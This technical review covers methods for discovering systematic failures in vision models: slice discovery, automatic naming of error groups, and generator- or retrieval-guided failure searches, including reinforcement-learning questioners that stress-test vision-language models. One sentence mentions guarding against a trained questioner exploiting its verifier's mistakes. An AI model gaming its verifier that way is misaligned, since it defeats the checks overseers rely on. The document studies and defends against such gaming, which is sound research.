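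An unsuitable embedding often gives groups that share a label but little else. On the gender classifier, for example, each GEORGE cluster mixed camera angles, lighting and obstructions. A general-purpose embedding of specialised images may give groups that look coherent but on which the model does no worse than usual. Eyuboglu and colleagues expected CLIP to represent X-rays poorly, so they trained embeddings on X-rays paired with radiologists' reports.

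Using too few slices hides a small failure in a larger group whose error rate looks normal. Sohoni and colleagues found that standard clustering missed small groups even when they were well separated, so GEORGE makes extra clusters and then filters out spurious ones. PlaneSpot chooses the number of clusters with a statistical criterion that rewards a good fit and penalises extra clusters. Neither rule guarantees that the clusters match the model's failures.

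With too many slices, the same failure appears in several similar slices, and some slices have high error rates only by chance. Suppose a model makes mistakes on a random 5% of 10,000 images. If a program divides the images at random into 100 equal groups, the worst group will typically have an error rate of about 11%. With 500 groups of 20, the worst will typically reach 25%. An engineer can detect most of these chance slices by fitting the slices on one set of images and measuring their error rates on another.

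The weight on errors is γ in Domino and the multiplier on confidence in PlaneSpot. In MCSD, λ is a weight on coherence, so raising it has the opposite effect. With too little weight on errors, the groups are coherent but the model performs normally on them, as it might on a group of all the photographs of motorways. Too much weight produces groups of mistakes that have nothing in common. When d'Eon and colleagues took the images with the highest loss, they got an unstructured set that included a squirrel holding a slice of pizza, which ImageNet labels "pizza". Eyuboglu and colleagues advise users to lower γ when slices look incoherent and raise it when the model does well on them.

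Giving too much weight to errors can also exaggerate a real problem. Plumb and colleagues imagine a model that is right on 90% of pictures of zebras with people. A method that returns only the other 10% makes the model seem to always fail on such pictures. In the stop-sign example, a slice containing only the 120 snowy images that the model got wrong would suggest an error rate of 100%, when the rate for snow is 40%. To get the correct figure, the engineer also has to find the snowy images that the model got right.

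Spotlight and MCSD also need a slice size. d'Eon and colleagues tried minimum sizes from 0.1% to 10% of the data. The smallest spotlights contained too few images to show a common theme, and the largest included too many unrelated ones. For images, d'Eon and colleagues chose 2%, or 200 out of 10,000. If a failure affects only 40 images, at least 160 of those 200 must be unaffected by it, and a person looking through them could easily miss the pattern.

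### Failures that form no cluster

Even with good settings, slicing can miss a factor, because a slice is one region of embedding space and a factor's images may be spread across several. Embeddings may place snowy motorways near other motorways and snowy villages near other villages. If snow made up 3% of every group in the stop-sign example, each group would have an error rate of about 5%, the same as the average, and all 120 snowy mistakes would go unnoticed. A region can also combine several factors, such as snow and dusk, without showing which of them matters. ImageNet's group of dogs may reflect breeds that are hard to tell apart rather than a factor.

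Embeddings also leave out some information. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) points out that training pushes a network to ignore nuisance variables, which may be exactly what an engineer wants to find by clustering the network's own embeddings. For example, differences in how a scanner records an image could lower accuracy without forming a visible cluster.

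Sohoni and colleagues partly answer this. A classifier's prediction depends only on its final embedding, so if its accuracy differs between two kinds of image in the same class, their distributions of embeddings must differ too. The argument is correct, but the difference may be only a shift towards the wrong answer. Noisy scans would then be mixed in with all the other mistakes, and their embeddings wouldn't show that they were noisy. The argument also doesn't apply to embeddings from a separate model such as CLIP, which might not encode scanner noise at all.

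A classifier that relies on a shortcut can similarly hide other properties. d'Eon and colleagues give the example of a bird classifier that has learned to recognise land and water backgrounds instead of birds. Its embeddings would mostly describe backgrounds, so Spotlight could do little to separate the types of bird.

Finally, all these methods need the failures to occur in the test images. Eyuboglu and colleagues explicitly assume that the training, validation and test images come from the same distribution. If only five of 10,000 test photographs show snow, a 40% error rate on them produces two mistakes, too few to form a slice. A larger test set would help here. If the test set has no snowy images, no clustering method can find the problem until someone collects, retrieves or generates some and adds them.

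## Naming what a group of errors shares

A slice discovery method gives the engineer a set of images on which the model often fails but doesn't explain what the images have in common. Any repair depends on identifying this correctly. *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (Johnson, Cabrera et al., 2023) points out that a company that acts on a wrong description wastes its effort and may even make the model worse on other images.

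Someone can look through the images and write down what they share, but this is slow. Most automatic methods compare the images with text instead.

### Matching phrases to a slice

CLIP puts images and text in the same embedding space, so a photograph of a snowy road should lie near the words "a snowy road". Domino uses this to find the phrase that best matches the average embedding of a slice. However, *HiBug2* (2025) points out that both Domino and a similar method by Jain and colleagues build their descriptions from a corpus fixed in advance. If the corpus doesn't mention snow, a slice of snowy roads gets some other name.

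The average may also reflect what is most common in the images rather than what makes the model fail on them. If every image in a slice shows a road, "a road" may match the slice well. *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions* (2025) found that Domino's descriptions could be too generic to identify what was unique to a slice. In one test, Domino's top slice contained 64% of the model's misses, and a short phrase is unlikely to describe such a broad group usefully. The method by Jain and colleagues, which looks for the direction separating errors from correct answers, gave the more specific description "wearing hat", but this covered only one of the properties that defined the weak slice.

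### Words from captions

*Discovering and Mitigating Visual Biases through Keyword Explanation* (Kim, Mo and colleagues, 2023) takes its words from captions instead of a fixed corpus. Its method, Bias-to-Text, works on one class at a time.

1. A captioning model describes each image that the classifier got wrong.
2. A keyword program picks out common words from the captions.
3. CLIP measures how similar each word is to the images. The word's score is its average similarity to the wrongly classified images minus its average similarity to the correctly classified ones.

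The third step removes words that only describe the class. For a classifier that often failed on waterbirds photographed on land, "bamboo forest" scored 3.61. "Bird" scored −0.09 because all the images showed birds. For a classifier that did badly on blond men, "man" scored 1.06 and "actress" scored −1.63.

The method also found failures that nobody had planted. On photographs of household objects from countries with different income levels, it returned "cave" for wardrobes and "fire" for stoves. Such keywords still need interpretation. "Cave", for example, reflected the dark places where wardrobes in poorer homes often stood. On images with artificial frost, the keyword was "window", because a frosted image looks like a view through a window. Some apparent failures were labeling errors, as when the keyword "bee" for the class "fly" led to photographs of bees mislabeled as flies.

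Kim and colleagues report a correlation of −0.95 between a keyword's score and the classifier's accuracy on images resembling the keyword. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because both numbers are calculated from CLIP's similarities for the same correctly and incorrectly classified images. The score is a difference between average similarities, and the accuracy depends on ranking the images by similarity. The two would therefore correlate strongly even if CLIP couldn't recognise what a keyword describes, such as bamboo.

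A better test is whether the keywords identify the right images. The researchers used the keywords to sort training images into groups and retrained the classifiers to do well on the worst group. Accuracy on that group rose from 47.7% to 90.4% for blond hair and from 62.6% to 90.7% for birds, about as high as with human group labels. But researchers already knew about both biases, and both are easy to describe in a caption.

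The choice of captioner had little effect on the main keywords. Five captioners all led to "man", "forest" and "beach", but only one led to "rainforest" or "lake". Kim and colleagues warn that captioners trained on web images may describe medical and satellite images poorly.

### Hypotheses from a language model

Someone still has to work out the pattern in a list of keywords. *LADDER* (Ghosh, Syed and colleagues, 2024) uses a language model to do this. The method first converts the classifier's embeddings into the space of a vision-language model. For each class, it subtracts the average embedding of the images the classifier got wrong from the average embedding of those it got right. It then searches a collection of captions or radiology reports for the 100 or 200 sentences that best match this difference.

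The language model uses these sentences to propose properties that the classifier may rely on, and writes several test sentences for each. The method decides which images have a property by measuring their similarity to its test sentences. If the classifier does much worse on the images without the property, those images form an error slice, which is named for the property they lack.

On X-rays of collapsed lungs, the retrieved sentences mentioned chest tubes, which a radiologist had also noticed by hand in the study by Oakden-Rayner and colleagues. The classifier was right about roughly 98% of the patients whom the method labeled as having a tube and 31% of the others. This gap is probably exaggerated, because the method labels patients using the same embedding that determines the classifier's answer, and it chose the sentences because they matched the difference between right and wrong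 answers. In their repair experiments, Ghosh and colleagues report 60.3% for an unrepaired classifier on patients without tubes, although a difference in measurement may explain part of the discrepancy.

A language model can find patterns that no single keyword expresses. In a toy dataset, every image of one class had a yellow box to the left of a red one, and the language model inferred from the captions that position mattered. A language model can also read metadata, which helped researchers find two gaps in the performance of a classifier of mammograms (breast X-rays). Accuracy differed by 19.5 points between patients aged 70 or over and the rest, and there was a 10-point gap between two ways of encoding brightness in the image file, a difference that captions are unlikely to mention.

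*GH-ESD* presents a similar method for object detectors. One source of hypotheses is a language model that lists likely difficulties from a short description of the task, such as "bicycle at night". The other is captions of individual objects, from which the language model infers properties that recur in the data. A vision-language model then looks at each object and answers whether the hypothesis is true of it. The program turns the answer into a score between 0 and 1:

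c = exp(yes) / (exp(yes) + exp(no))

Here "yes" and "no" are the raw numbers the model assigns to the two answers. If the hypothesis describes a real weakness, the detector should make more errors as c rises. The program keeps objects with c above 0.5, fits straight lines to the errors in a sliding window of objects, and accepts the hypothesis if the steepest slope exceeds 0.2. It rejected "very distant cars" because the errors showed no consistent trend.

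This rule is lenient. In a window where c runs from 0.90 to 0.95, a rise of only one percentage point in the error rate gives a slope of 0.2, and taking the steepest of many slopes makes such a slope more likely to occur by chance. But the results don't seem to depend on this leniency. A stricter version that required a strong and statistically significant rank correlation scored 0.78 on a combined measure of precision and recall, compared with 0.77 for the original.

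Describing failures in whole sentences worked better than combining tags, as *HiBug2* does. A language model judged 74% of the method's 102 slices relevant to failures that experts had defined, compared with 36% of *HiBug2*'s 3,666 slices. The same model had helped write the 102 hypotheses, so its judgements may be biased towards them. The advantage makes sense for failures such as "a dumpster that looks like a truck", since the separate tags "dumpster" and "truck" don't express the resemblance.

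Hypotheses from the task description contributed much more than those from captions. Among the ten objects that best matched each expert-defined failure, the share that truly belonged to it was 0.62 with hypotheses from the task description alone, 0.21 with those from captions alone, and 0.73 with both. Most of the success therefore came from hypotheses that a language model could write without seeing an image. These resemble a list of factors written in advance, though one that can cover many more kinds of difficulty. *GH-ESD* acknowledges that the generated hypotheses may be incomplete.

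### Reports and metadata

Hospitals already have text about their images, and that text may mention things a captioner would miss. Liu and colleagues extend Domino by combining embeddings of X-rays, radiology reports and metadata. To name a slice, they look for words that are more prominent in its reports than in those of correctly classified images from the same class. They weight each word by TF-IDF, which gives less weight to words that occur in most documents. They then use a medical vision-language model to check whether each word matches the misclassified images better than the correctly classified ones.

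They tested this on classifiers with three planted faults. The table shows the words they found and, for the ten most probable images in the best slice, the average share that had the planted property.

| Planted fault | Most distinctive words | Images only | Best combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious correlation with medical devices | "tube", "line" | 0.57 | 0.64 (images and metadata) |
| Too few side views in training | "lateral" | 0.62 | 0.91 (metadata only) |
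| Wrong labels on some frontal views | "portable" | 0.67 | 0.74 (reports and metadata) |

The 0.91 isn't surprising, since the metadata record the view directly. On the third fault, metadata alone scored 0.36, and half the combinations did no better than taking all the misclassified images without forming slices. The researchers attribute this partly to the small number of affected images in each test set of 300.

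The word "portable" is related to the view, though not obviously, because portable machines take X-rays from the front. The researchers could interpret the word because they had planted the fault. An engineer who saw only the word might blame the machine or the patients' condition, since hospitals often use portable machines for people too ill to move. Each explanation would call for a different repair.

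### When the captioner makes mistakes

A biased captioner could produce misleading names, but Parent and colleagues offer a proof that this is less of a problem than it seems. In their tool, SPELUNKA, a language model extracts objects and descriptions from the captions, and a clustering program merges synonyms such as "TV" and "television". The tool then compares how often each item occurs in the images that a vision-language model ranks highest for a query with how often it occurs in the whole collection.

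Suppose a share p of the images in a set have some property. Let α be the captioner's hit rate, the chance that it mentions the property when it is present, and β its false-alarm rate, the chance that it mentions the property when it is absent. The expected share of captions that mention it is

αp + β(1 − p) = β + (α − β)p

Now let p1 be the true share among the top-ranked images and p0 the true share in the whole collection. Subtracting one expected share from the other removes the separate β:

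observed shift = (α − β)(p1 − p0)

If α is greater than β, the observed shift is smaller than the true one but has the same sign. For example, with α = 0.7 and β = 0.1, a property present in 24% of the top images and 3% of the collection appears in 24.4% and 11.8% of their captions, a shift of 12.6 points instead of 21.

The algebra is correct, but it assumes that the captioner has the same α and β in both sets. If the rates are α1 and β1 for the top-ranked images and α0 and β0 for the collection, the result is

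observed shift = (α0 − β0)(p1 − p0) + p1(α1 − α0) + (1 − p1)(β1 − β0)

The last two terms come from the captioner, and they can make a shift appear where none exists. Suppose half the people smile in both the top-ranked portraits and the collection, but the top-ranked portraits are clearer, so the captioner mentions 80% of their smiles and only 60% of those in the collection. If it also wrongly mentions a smile for 10% of the unsmiling people in each set, smiling appears ten points more common among the top-ranked portraits. SPELUNKA would normally report this shift, because its usual threshold is five points.

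The assumption is even less safe when comparing a model's errors with its correct answers, because images that are hard for the model may also be hard for the captioner. In the stop-sign example, snow appears in 24% of the mistakes and 1.9% of the correctly classified images. Suppose the captioner has α = 0.7 and β = 0.1 on the correctly classified images, but α = 0.3 and β = 0.03 on the mistakes, many of which are dark. Its captions then mention snow in 11.1% of the correctly classified images and 9.5% of the mistakes. This hides the link between snow and the mistakes, even though the captioner is better than chance on both sets. An engineer could check for this by labelling a small sample from each set by hand and estimating α and β separately for each.

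The proof is also no help with a property that the captioner never mentions, because α and β are then both zero, and so is the observed shift, whatever the true shift is. A captioner could easily leave out slight blur or the height of the camera. The extraction step loses more information because it limits each item to two words. It would keep "dumpster" but drop the dumpster's resemblance to a truck.

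The number of images matters too. A further theorem by Parent and colleagues bounds the random error. With probability at least 1 − δ, the observed shift differs from (α − β) times the true one by no more than

√(½ (1/k + 1/n) ln(4/δ))

where k is the number of top-ranked images and n the size of the collection. For 100 top images out of 2,000 and δ = 0.05, this is about 15 points, so the theorem guarantees nothing about a shift of five points. The bound is conservative, and in practice the researchers decide which shifts to report by resampling the images and checking that the 95% confidence interval excludes zero.

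Their experiments give some reassurance. They turned half of a set of television photographs grey and queried a CLIP model for "expensive". None of the top 20 images was grey, and the tool identified "black-and-white" as the most biased feature. They also took 15 associations that particular models showed on one collection of faces and tested them on another, where 14 had the same sign. This suggests that the associations come from the models rather than from one collection. The second test is less informative about captioner errors, which could occur in both collections.

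A shift shows an association, which may not be a failure. For example, one model ranked smiling faces higher for the query "good", and a person has to decide whether that is a fault. The researchers say their tool does not assess harm or relevance and cannot replace human judgement.

### Whether people find the right name

People can also misread a slice. Johnson and colleagues tested how often this happens, using a model that detects objects in everyday photographs. For each of five kinds of object (airplanes, trains, giraffes, skis and broccoli), they produced four slices with Domino, four with PlaneSpot, and four by choosing errors at random.

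Fifteen computer science students, all with some knowledge of machine learning, each looked at twelve slices without knowing which method had produced them. They first saw 40 random images of the object, then the top 20 images in each slice, with the errors marked. For every slice, they described one group of images they thought the model did badly on, selected the images that matched their description, and rated how hard the slice was to describe. Three participants saw each of the 60 slices, so the study collected 180 hypotheses.

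To test a hypothesis, the researchers used CLIP to find new images that might match it and checked them by hand. They found at least 15 matching images for each of 136 hypotheses. A hypothesis counted as correct if the model's accuracy on the matching images was at least 20 points lower than on a comparison sample of the same object.

| Source of the images | Correct hypotheses | Average number of matching images, out of 20 |
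|---|---|---|
| Random errors | 35% | 8.8 |
| PlaneSpot | 49% | 12.8 |
| Domino | 73% | 12.9 |

Participants found the Domino and PlaneSpot slices easier to describe than random errors. But only the Domino slices led to significantly more correct hypotheses than random errors did, and about half of the hypotheses from PlaneSpot slices were wrong.

A slice's coherence did not predict whether the hypothesis was correct. Among the slices from the two tools, the number of images that matched the description had a rank correlation of only 0.08 with the size of the performance gap. Even when at least 15 of the 20 images matched, only 60% of hypotheses were correct, compared with 61% for all hypotheses from these tools. With fewer than 90 hypotheses, a weak relation is still possible, but a strong one is unlikely. This is a problem for methods whose main evidence is that their slices look coherent.

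Johnson and colleagues suggest that the tools, which look for high error rates, may select the failed members of a group instead of a fair sample. In the earlier zebra example this exaggerated a real weakness, but it can also make a harmless property look like a weakness. Suppose the stop-sign detector makes mistakes on 100 of 2,000 motorway photographs, an error rate of 5%, the same as its average. A tool could put 20 of these mistakes into one slice. Everyone would describe the slice as "motorways" and all 20 images would match, but the hypothesis that the detector is worse on motorways would be wrong.

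People also often disagreed about what a slice showed. All three participants gave equivalent descriptions, such as "broccoli on pizza", for only 25% of the Domino and PlaneSpot slices, and all three gave different ones for 30%. The researchers suggest that disagreement could be useful, since a team could discuss and test several explanations of the same slice.

The exact percentages are uncertain because it is hard to find a fair sample of images that match a description. CLIP tended to retrieve clear, typical views. The model detected broccoli in 88% of the images that CLIP ranked closest to "a photo of broccoli", but in only 58% of all the broccoli images. With other ways of choosing the images, the overall share of correct hypotheses ranged from 37% to 68%, but Domino always did best and random errors always did worst. The study also couldn't test the 44 hypotheses with too few matching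 images, so it reveals little about rare failures.

### Testing the name on the whole group

This study used tools from 2022–2023, and its participants had to write every description themselves, so its results may not carry over to newer methods that propose names and test them. Methods that compare failed images with correct ones should also be less prone to the motorway mistake, because motorways would be about equally common in both sets.

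*What Is Wrong with My Model?* (2024) treats a discovered slice only as a source of hypotheses. Its own method starts from a description and tries to find every matching example, including those the model got right, so that a user can measure the model's accuracy on the whole group.

*VISLIX* (Yan, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) combines naming and testing in an interactive tool for object detectors. For each error, a vision-language model answers questions about the object and its surroundings, and a language model generates up to ten follow-up questions before writing an explanation. The language model then summarises the explanations for the whole slice. In one example, the detector mistook barrels for a car, and the wider view showed that the barrels were in a motorcycle's sidecar. Users can correct an explanation, or describe a new slice in words and see the detector's performance on it.

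Studies of people using such tools still seem to be rare. Yan and colleagues report from an expert study and three use cases that their tool gives comprehensive insights. Experts can find a tool helpful, though, and still form incorrect hypotheses. The students found PlaneSpot's slices much easier to describe than random errors, but their descriptions were not significantly more likely to be right.

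## Searching for failures with generated and retrieved images

When the test images don't show a factor such as snow, an engineer can get new images from an image generator or a much larger collection of photographs. Choosing them at random would be a slow way to find failures, because a good model fails on few images. Search methods instead use the model's responses to guide the search towards images it does badly on.

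### Following the classifier through a generator

The InfoStyleGAN study of traffic signs varied one coordinate of a generator's code at a time, but a single image factor can depend on several coordinates. Li and Xu (2021), in *Discover the Unknown Biased Attribute of an Image Classifier*, instead search for the direction in the code space along which a classifier's output changes most. A person can then view images generated along that direction to see what changes.

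The search takes N steps from a starting code along a direction w, generates an image at each step and runs the classifier on it. The first loss term is

L1 = −log [ 1/(N − 1) × sum over i of |p(i+1) − p(i)| ]

where p(i) is the probability that the classifier gives for its target on image i. Suppose the stop-sign detector's outputs along five images are 0.95, 0.90, 0.70, 0.40 and 0.30. The average change is about 0.16 and the loss is 1.8. If the output changed by only 0.01 at each step, the loss would be 4.6. Minimising it turns w towards whatever moves the output.

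The easiest way to move the output is to remove the stop sign, which would reveal nothing. The second term therefore penalises overlap with the target's own direction, wt, which Li and Xu learn from labels:

L2 = w · wt + sum over k of w · wk

Each wk is the direction of a factor that the user already knows about and wants to exclude. The search minimises L1 + λL2, where λ sets the strength of the penalty. (As printed, the formula would reward a direction opposite to wt over a perpendicular one. Li and Xu want a perpendicular one, which requires the size of each product without its sign.)

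The search found that a classifier that predicted gender from faces was not robust to head pose. When Li and Xu excluded pose, age, glasses and smiling, it found lighting and baldness. With other classifiers, it found the shade of a cat's fur, the layout of a conference room, whether a tower was the Eiffel Tower, and the number of beds in a bedroom, which few people would have put on a list of factors to test.

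The measurements are less convincing than the pictures. Li and Xu planted known biases in classifiers of simple images and compared the direction their method found with the true one, in 480 settings. The average cosine similarity, ignoring sign, was 0.23 on one dataset and 0.17 on the other, where 1 means the same direction and 0 a perpendicular one. But the codes had ten coordinates, and a random direction in ten dimensions would average about 0.26, so these averages give no evidence that the method got closer to the planted factor than chance would. It did avoid the target's direction better than its rivals. On faces, where the codes had 512 coordinates, chance would give about 0.04 and the method scored 0.06 and 0.17.

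As in the traffic-sign study, the search is limited to images that the generator can produce. The method counts any change in the output as a failure, even from 1.00 to 0.90, so it finds factors that the classifier is sensitive to. The engineer still has to check whether those factors cause wrong answers. Some changes in the output are also correct, since a detector's output should fall if the sign is disappearing. On the simple images, the output changed about twice as much along the discovered directions as along the true ones, which Li and Xu attribute to the target itself changing.

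The search can also merge factors. If a step in brightness lowers the detector's output by 0.03 and a step in snowfall lowers it by 0.04, a step of the same length along the best mixture of the two lowers it by 0.05, so the search changes both factors together rather than either one alone.

### Describing a failure and generating more of it

A text-to-image generator covers a far wider range of scenes, and its prompts already describe the factors in words. To discover bugs in vision models, Wiles and colleagues (2022) combined the generator Imagen with the captioning model Flamingo in a loop.

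1. Generate many images of a class from a plain prompt, such as "a realistic photograph of a fly (insect)", and measure how often the classifier fails.
2. Sort the failures by the wrong answer given, optionally group similar ones, and caption them.
3. Generate new images from each caption and measure the failure rate again. A caption describes a failure if its rate is well above that of the plain prompt.
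4. Shorten the caption by testing its sentences one at a time and dropping adjectives.

In the main experiment, an image counted as a failure only if none of the classifier's top three answers was the true class or a close relative of it. The table shows the loop's results for a ResNet-50.

| Class | Discovered description | Failure rate, plain prompt | Failure rate, with description | Rise in one particular confusion |
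|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fly | On a flower | 0.48% | 4.11% | 497-fold (bee) |
| Crayfish | In a net | 0.93% | 6.31% | 3,721-fold (chainlink fence) |
| Persian cat | Green background | 0.11% | 0.64% | 14-fold (snow leopard) |

The multiples are huge because the baseline rates are tiny. The classifier mistook a fly on a flower for a bee in only 0.72% of the images. Measuring the baseline rate at which it confused Persian cats with snow leopards took 9.1 million images, so the loop can require a lot of computing.

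The third step generates new images, so it tests the description on the whole group and not just on the failures that suggested it. The step still relies on the generator drawing the right object, and Imagen drew the wrong one for 1.45% of unambiguous prompts. The classifier's failure rate on each of the three plain prompts was lower than that, so some of the baseline failures may have been correct answers about wrong images. Adding a description to the prompt can raise the generator's error rate. For example, a prompt for a saltshaker with a slice of lemon on its side produced an image with a lemon but no visible saltshaker. If a description raises the share of images without the object from 1% to 6%, the measured failure rate can rise by five percentage points without any weakness in the classifier.

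Wiles and colleagues therefore repeated the test with other images. On 30 images from another generator, DALL·E 2, the classifier never mistook a fly for a bee with the plain prompt but did so nine times when the fly was on a flower. The evidence from real photographs was weaker. Among 30 search results for each query, confusions with bees rose from zero to two and those with chainlink fences from zero to four.

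A larger check covered 36 more confusions, using the first 100 search results for each prompt and five copies of the classifier. Only six of the confusions occurred. For example, the classifiers labeled 1.1% of ordinary robin photographs "hummingbird", compared with 10.3% of those retrieved for flying robins. The other 30 never occurred, with or without the description, and the researchers suggest that they had too few photographs. That can't explain every case, because the classifier labeled 75% of the generated envelopes with a red dot "ping-pong ball", and 100 matching photographs would have been enough to reveal such a frequent error. Either the search results didn't match the description or the generated envelopes looked unlike real ones.

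The loop also missed a worse problem than the one it found for Persian cats. When the researchers prompted the generator for cats walking in snow, the failure rate was 8.15%, compared with 0.64% for a green background. The generator seldom puts a Persian cat in snow unless the prompt mentions it, so the first step produced few such images to learn from. The search doesn't use a hand-written list of factors, but the images the generator tends to produce limit it in much the same way.

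### Searching with a person

*Adaptive Testing of Computer Vision Models* (Gao, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) introduces AdaVision, a tool for testing vision models on real images with a user's help. The user types a topic such as "stop sign", and CLIP retrieves matching images from LAION-5B, a collection of five billion images with text. The user then marks a few of the tested model's answers as right or wrong, and can mark an image as off-topic if it doesn't show the topic or is unrealistic for the intended use.

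The next retrieval looks for images that fit the topic and also resemble earlier failures. AdaVision mixes the embeddings of up to three images, preferring failures, into one embedding qi. It then combines this with the embedding of the topic's text, qt:

q = [sin((1 − λ)α) / sin α] × qi + [sin(λα) / sin α] × qt

Here α is the angle between the two embeddings and λ is a random number between 0 and 1. When λ is near 0, the search retrieves images similar to the failures, and when λ is near 1, it retrieves images that match the text. Small classifiers, retrained after each round, rank likely failures first. When a topic stops producing failures, the language model GPT-3 suggests others. Its prompts include topics that have already produced many failures and requests such as "List conditions that would make a stop sign hard to see."

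In the user study, 40 people with graduate-level training tested strong models for image classification, object detection and captioning. Each spent one round of 15 to 20 minutes with the full tool and another with plain CLIP search. They found nearly twice as many failing images with the full tool, and 12 of the 40 found at least two distinct bugs with it, compared with one person using plain search. In one bug, Google's commercial detector missed stop signs partly covered by snow. Plain search lacked the topic suggestions, automatic ranking and steered retrieval, so it is unclear from the study which of these helped most. In a separate test on 12 topics, steered retrieval alone found more failures than searching by topic name.

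Gao and colleagues then compared the topics with Domino's descriptions on six object classes. For each topic, they retrieved 50 new matching images, leaving out any that AdaVision's users had already seen.

| Source of the images | Failure rate, ViT-H/14 | Failure rate, ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain description of the class | 1.3% | 15.7% |
| Domino, two captioning variants | 8.6% and 7.3% | 20.4% and 25.5% |
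| AdaVision | 28.5% | 56.9% |

The users searched only for failures of the first model, a large vision transformer, but the topics also carried over well to the second. Domino had a harder task, since it could learn only from ImageNet's validation images and had no person to refine its descriptions. One captioning variant produced nonsensical or irrelevant descriptions for 62% of its topics and the other for 33%. The comparison excludes these topics. But the researchers also picked the five AdaVision topics per class with the most failures, so the figures describe the best finds of a session.

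The person prevents many false failures by rejecting bad images, and judges the model's answer wrong only if the object it names isn't in the picture. Both checks depend on the person judging the image correctly. The person also largely determines what gets searched by choosing which topics to pursue, but the search can only retrieve images that are in LAION-5B. Gao and colleagues warn that this dataset may not suit medical or satellite images.

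They also tried to fix the larger model by training it on 600 images from the topics. Accuracy on new images from those topics rose from 72.6% to 91.2%, while accuracy on ImageNet stayed at 88.4%. Training instead on 600 images retrieved with only a plain description of the class raised accuracy on the topics to 82.5%. So more than half of the gain came from having extra images of the right classes, and the rest came from targeting the known failures. In Sarkar's toy experiment, targeted data had shown no such advantage.

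### Training a model to ask hard questions

Vision-language models answer questions, so a search can also vary the question. Jain, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Failure Modes in Vision–Language Models using RL*, train one model to write questions that another gets wrong. They use reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to earn a higher reward. A third model, the verifier, checks each question and answer. The reward for a question is

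R = a × (new meaning + new form) × V × (1 − C) − b × (1 − V)

V is 1 if the question is clear, requires the image and has one unambiguous answer, and C is 1 if the tested model answers correctly. The questioner therefore gets a positive reward only for a valid question that the model answers incorrectly, and it gets a penalty of b for an invalid question. "New meaning" is low if the question resembles one that the model has already failed on the same image. "New form" is 1/(1 + n), where n is the number of earlier questions in memory with the same opening words. For example, if nine earlier questions began with "How many", a tenth scores 0.1 for "new form".

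The test used 1,000 everyday photographs. The tested model failed 47.6% of the trained questioner's valid questions, 39.9% of those from the best rival method, and 32.2% of those from an untrained questioner. The trained questioner's questions required 126 distinct skills, such as reading signs or comparing parts. The untrained questioner's required 109, the most of any baseline. The model didn't necessarily fail at all of these skills. The trained questioners covered eleven skills that no baseline did, including damage detection, with an average failure rate of about 50%. The baselines covered six that the trained questioners missed, with an average of about 28%. The overall counts include only skills that appeared in more than 20 questions, so a method may have tested a skill a few times without it being counted.

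A higher failure rate can result from a narrower search. Removing both novelty terms raised the failure rate to 66.7% but cut the number of skills to 108, because the questioner kept generating a few kinds of question that reliably caused failures, such as counting.

False failures can come from the verifier or from the questions. For the final scores, the researchers used a separate model, Gemini 3 Flash, to guard against a questioner that had learned to exploit its verifier's mistakes. Human judges agreed with Gemini 3 Flash on whether a question was valid in 80% of cases, and on whether the answer was wrong in 75%. That is a lot of disagreement when the two best methods are less than eight points apart, although the researchers say that their human study confirms the gain. Questions also became more convoluted during training. To answer one of them, a model must find the traffic light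 that is immediately left of a train and south-west of the stop sign above it. A model could recognize everything in that photograph and still answer wrongly because it misread the question.

Hashmi, Zolfaghari and colleagues (2026), in *VisionPsy-Nano*, ran a similar loop without training the questioner, to find out what to fix in a small model for phones. A much larger "teacher" model writes up to four questions about an image, grades the answers, and rewrites a catalogue of weaknesses that guides its next questions. The loop draws images from 52 sources, choosing source s with probability proportional to

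ε/52 + (1 − ε) × rs

where rs is the failure rate on that source so far and ε, set at 0.35, keeps some of the sampling even.

The catalogue started with 13 suspected weaknesses. Over 300 rounds the teacher added 24, including miscounting in cluttered scenes, misreading stem-and-leaf plots and answering simple arithmetic with gibberish. All 24 had appeared by round 51, and a further 10,872 graded questions added none. Hashmi and colleagues conclude that the catalogue saturates quickly. But the search may have missed other weaknesses, because the teacher deliberately returned to known ones and sorted every failure under one of 19 fixed labels. The teacher also writes the expected answers and grades the responses, so its own mistakes about an image can enter the catalogue as the small model's failures.

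Both systems test a model with new questions about existing images. They can reveal that the model can't count cars in the snow, but only if the collection contains images of snow.

### Adding the missing snow with an editor

Current image editors can change a real photograph according to a written instruction. Majumdar and colleagues used a fixed list of such changes on a robot's camera images, but a search could let a model propose the changes. *Distill the Visual Evidence, Not Just the Answer* (2026) describes a method that already does part of this. It takes a question about an image, asks for a small edit that would make one of the wrong answers true, and sends the instruction to the editor Qwen-Image-3.0. This succeeded on 4,396 of 5,079 attempts, at a total cost of about 643 yuan. The images were made for training, but an engineer could run a detector on similar ones and keep the kinds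 of edit that make it fail.

Editing errors would mislead such a search in two ways. If the editor fails to add the snow, the detector may pass without having been tested on snow. In *LEDGE* (2026), an editor with correct instructions repaired only 512 of 1,324 generated images that didn't match their prompts, and a common fault was that the object it was told to add was still missing. If the editor changes too much, it may damage the sign, and the detector may then fail because of the damage rather than the snow. *PaintBench* (2026) tested eleven editors, including GPT-Image-2 and Nano-Banana-2, and found a pervasive tendency to over-edit. A search guided by the detector's errors would favour these damaged images.

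### Severe failures of unknown frequency

Because a search favors images that the model gets wrong, its failure rate can't be used to estimate how often the model fails in use. Suppose a search for stop-sign failures finds that snow causes errors and makes half of its images snowy. If the detector is wrong on 40% of the snowy images and 3.9% of the others, its error rate in the search is 22%. Its real error rate is 5%, because only 3% of the test photographs show snow.

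An engineer who knew both frequencies could undo this by weighting. Each snowy image would count 0.03/0.5 = 0.06 times and each of the others 0.97/0.5 = 1.94 times, which brings the average back to 5%. But nobody knows how the frequency of each kind of scene in generated images or steered retrieval compares with its frequency in the world. For example, 9% of the crayfish that Imagen generated were blue, while Wiles and colleagues cite an estimate of one in 10,000 for real ones. Weighting also can't account for scenes that the search never reaches.

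The reported failure rates vary accordingly. The small phone model failed fully or partly on 78.3% of its graded questions, which Hashmi and colleagues attribute directly to steering towards failures. In the reinforcement-learning study, one model's failure rate rose from 29% to 39% when a larger model wrote the questions. Generated images can also understate the failure rate. The ResNet-50 failed on 0.93% of plainly generated images of crayfish but on 18% of ImageNet's test photographs of them, probably because the generator draws typical, easy views.

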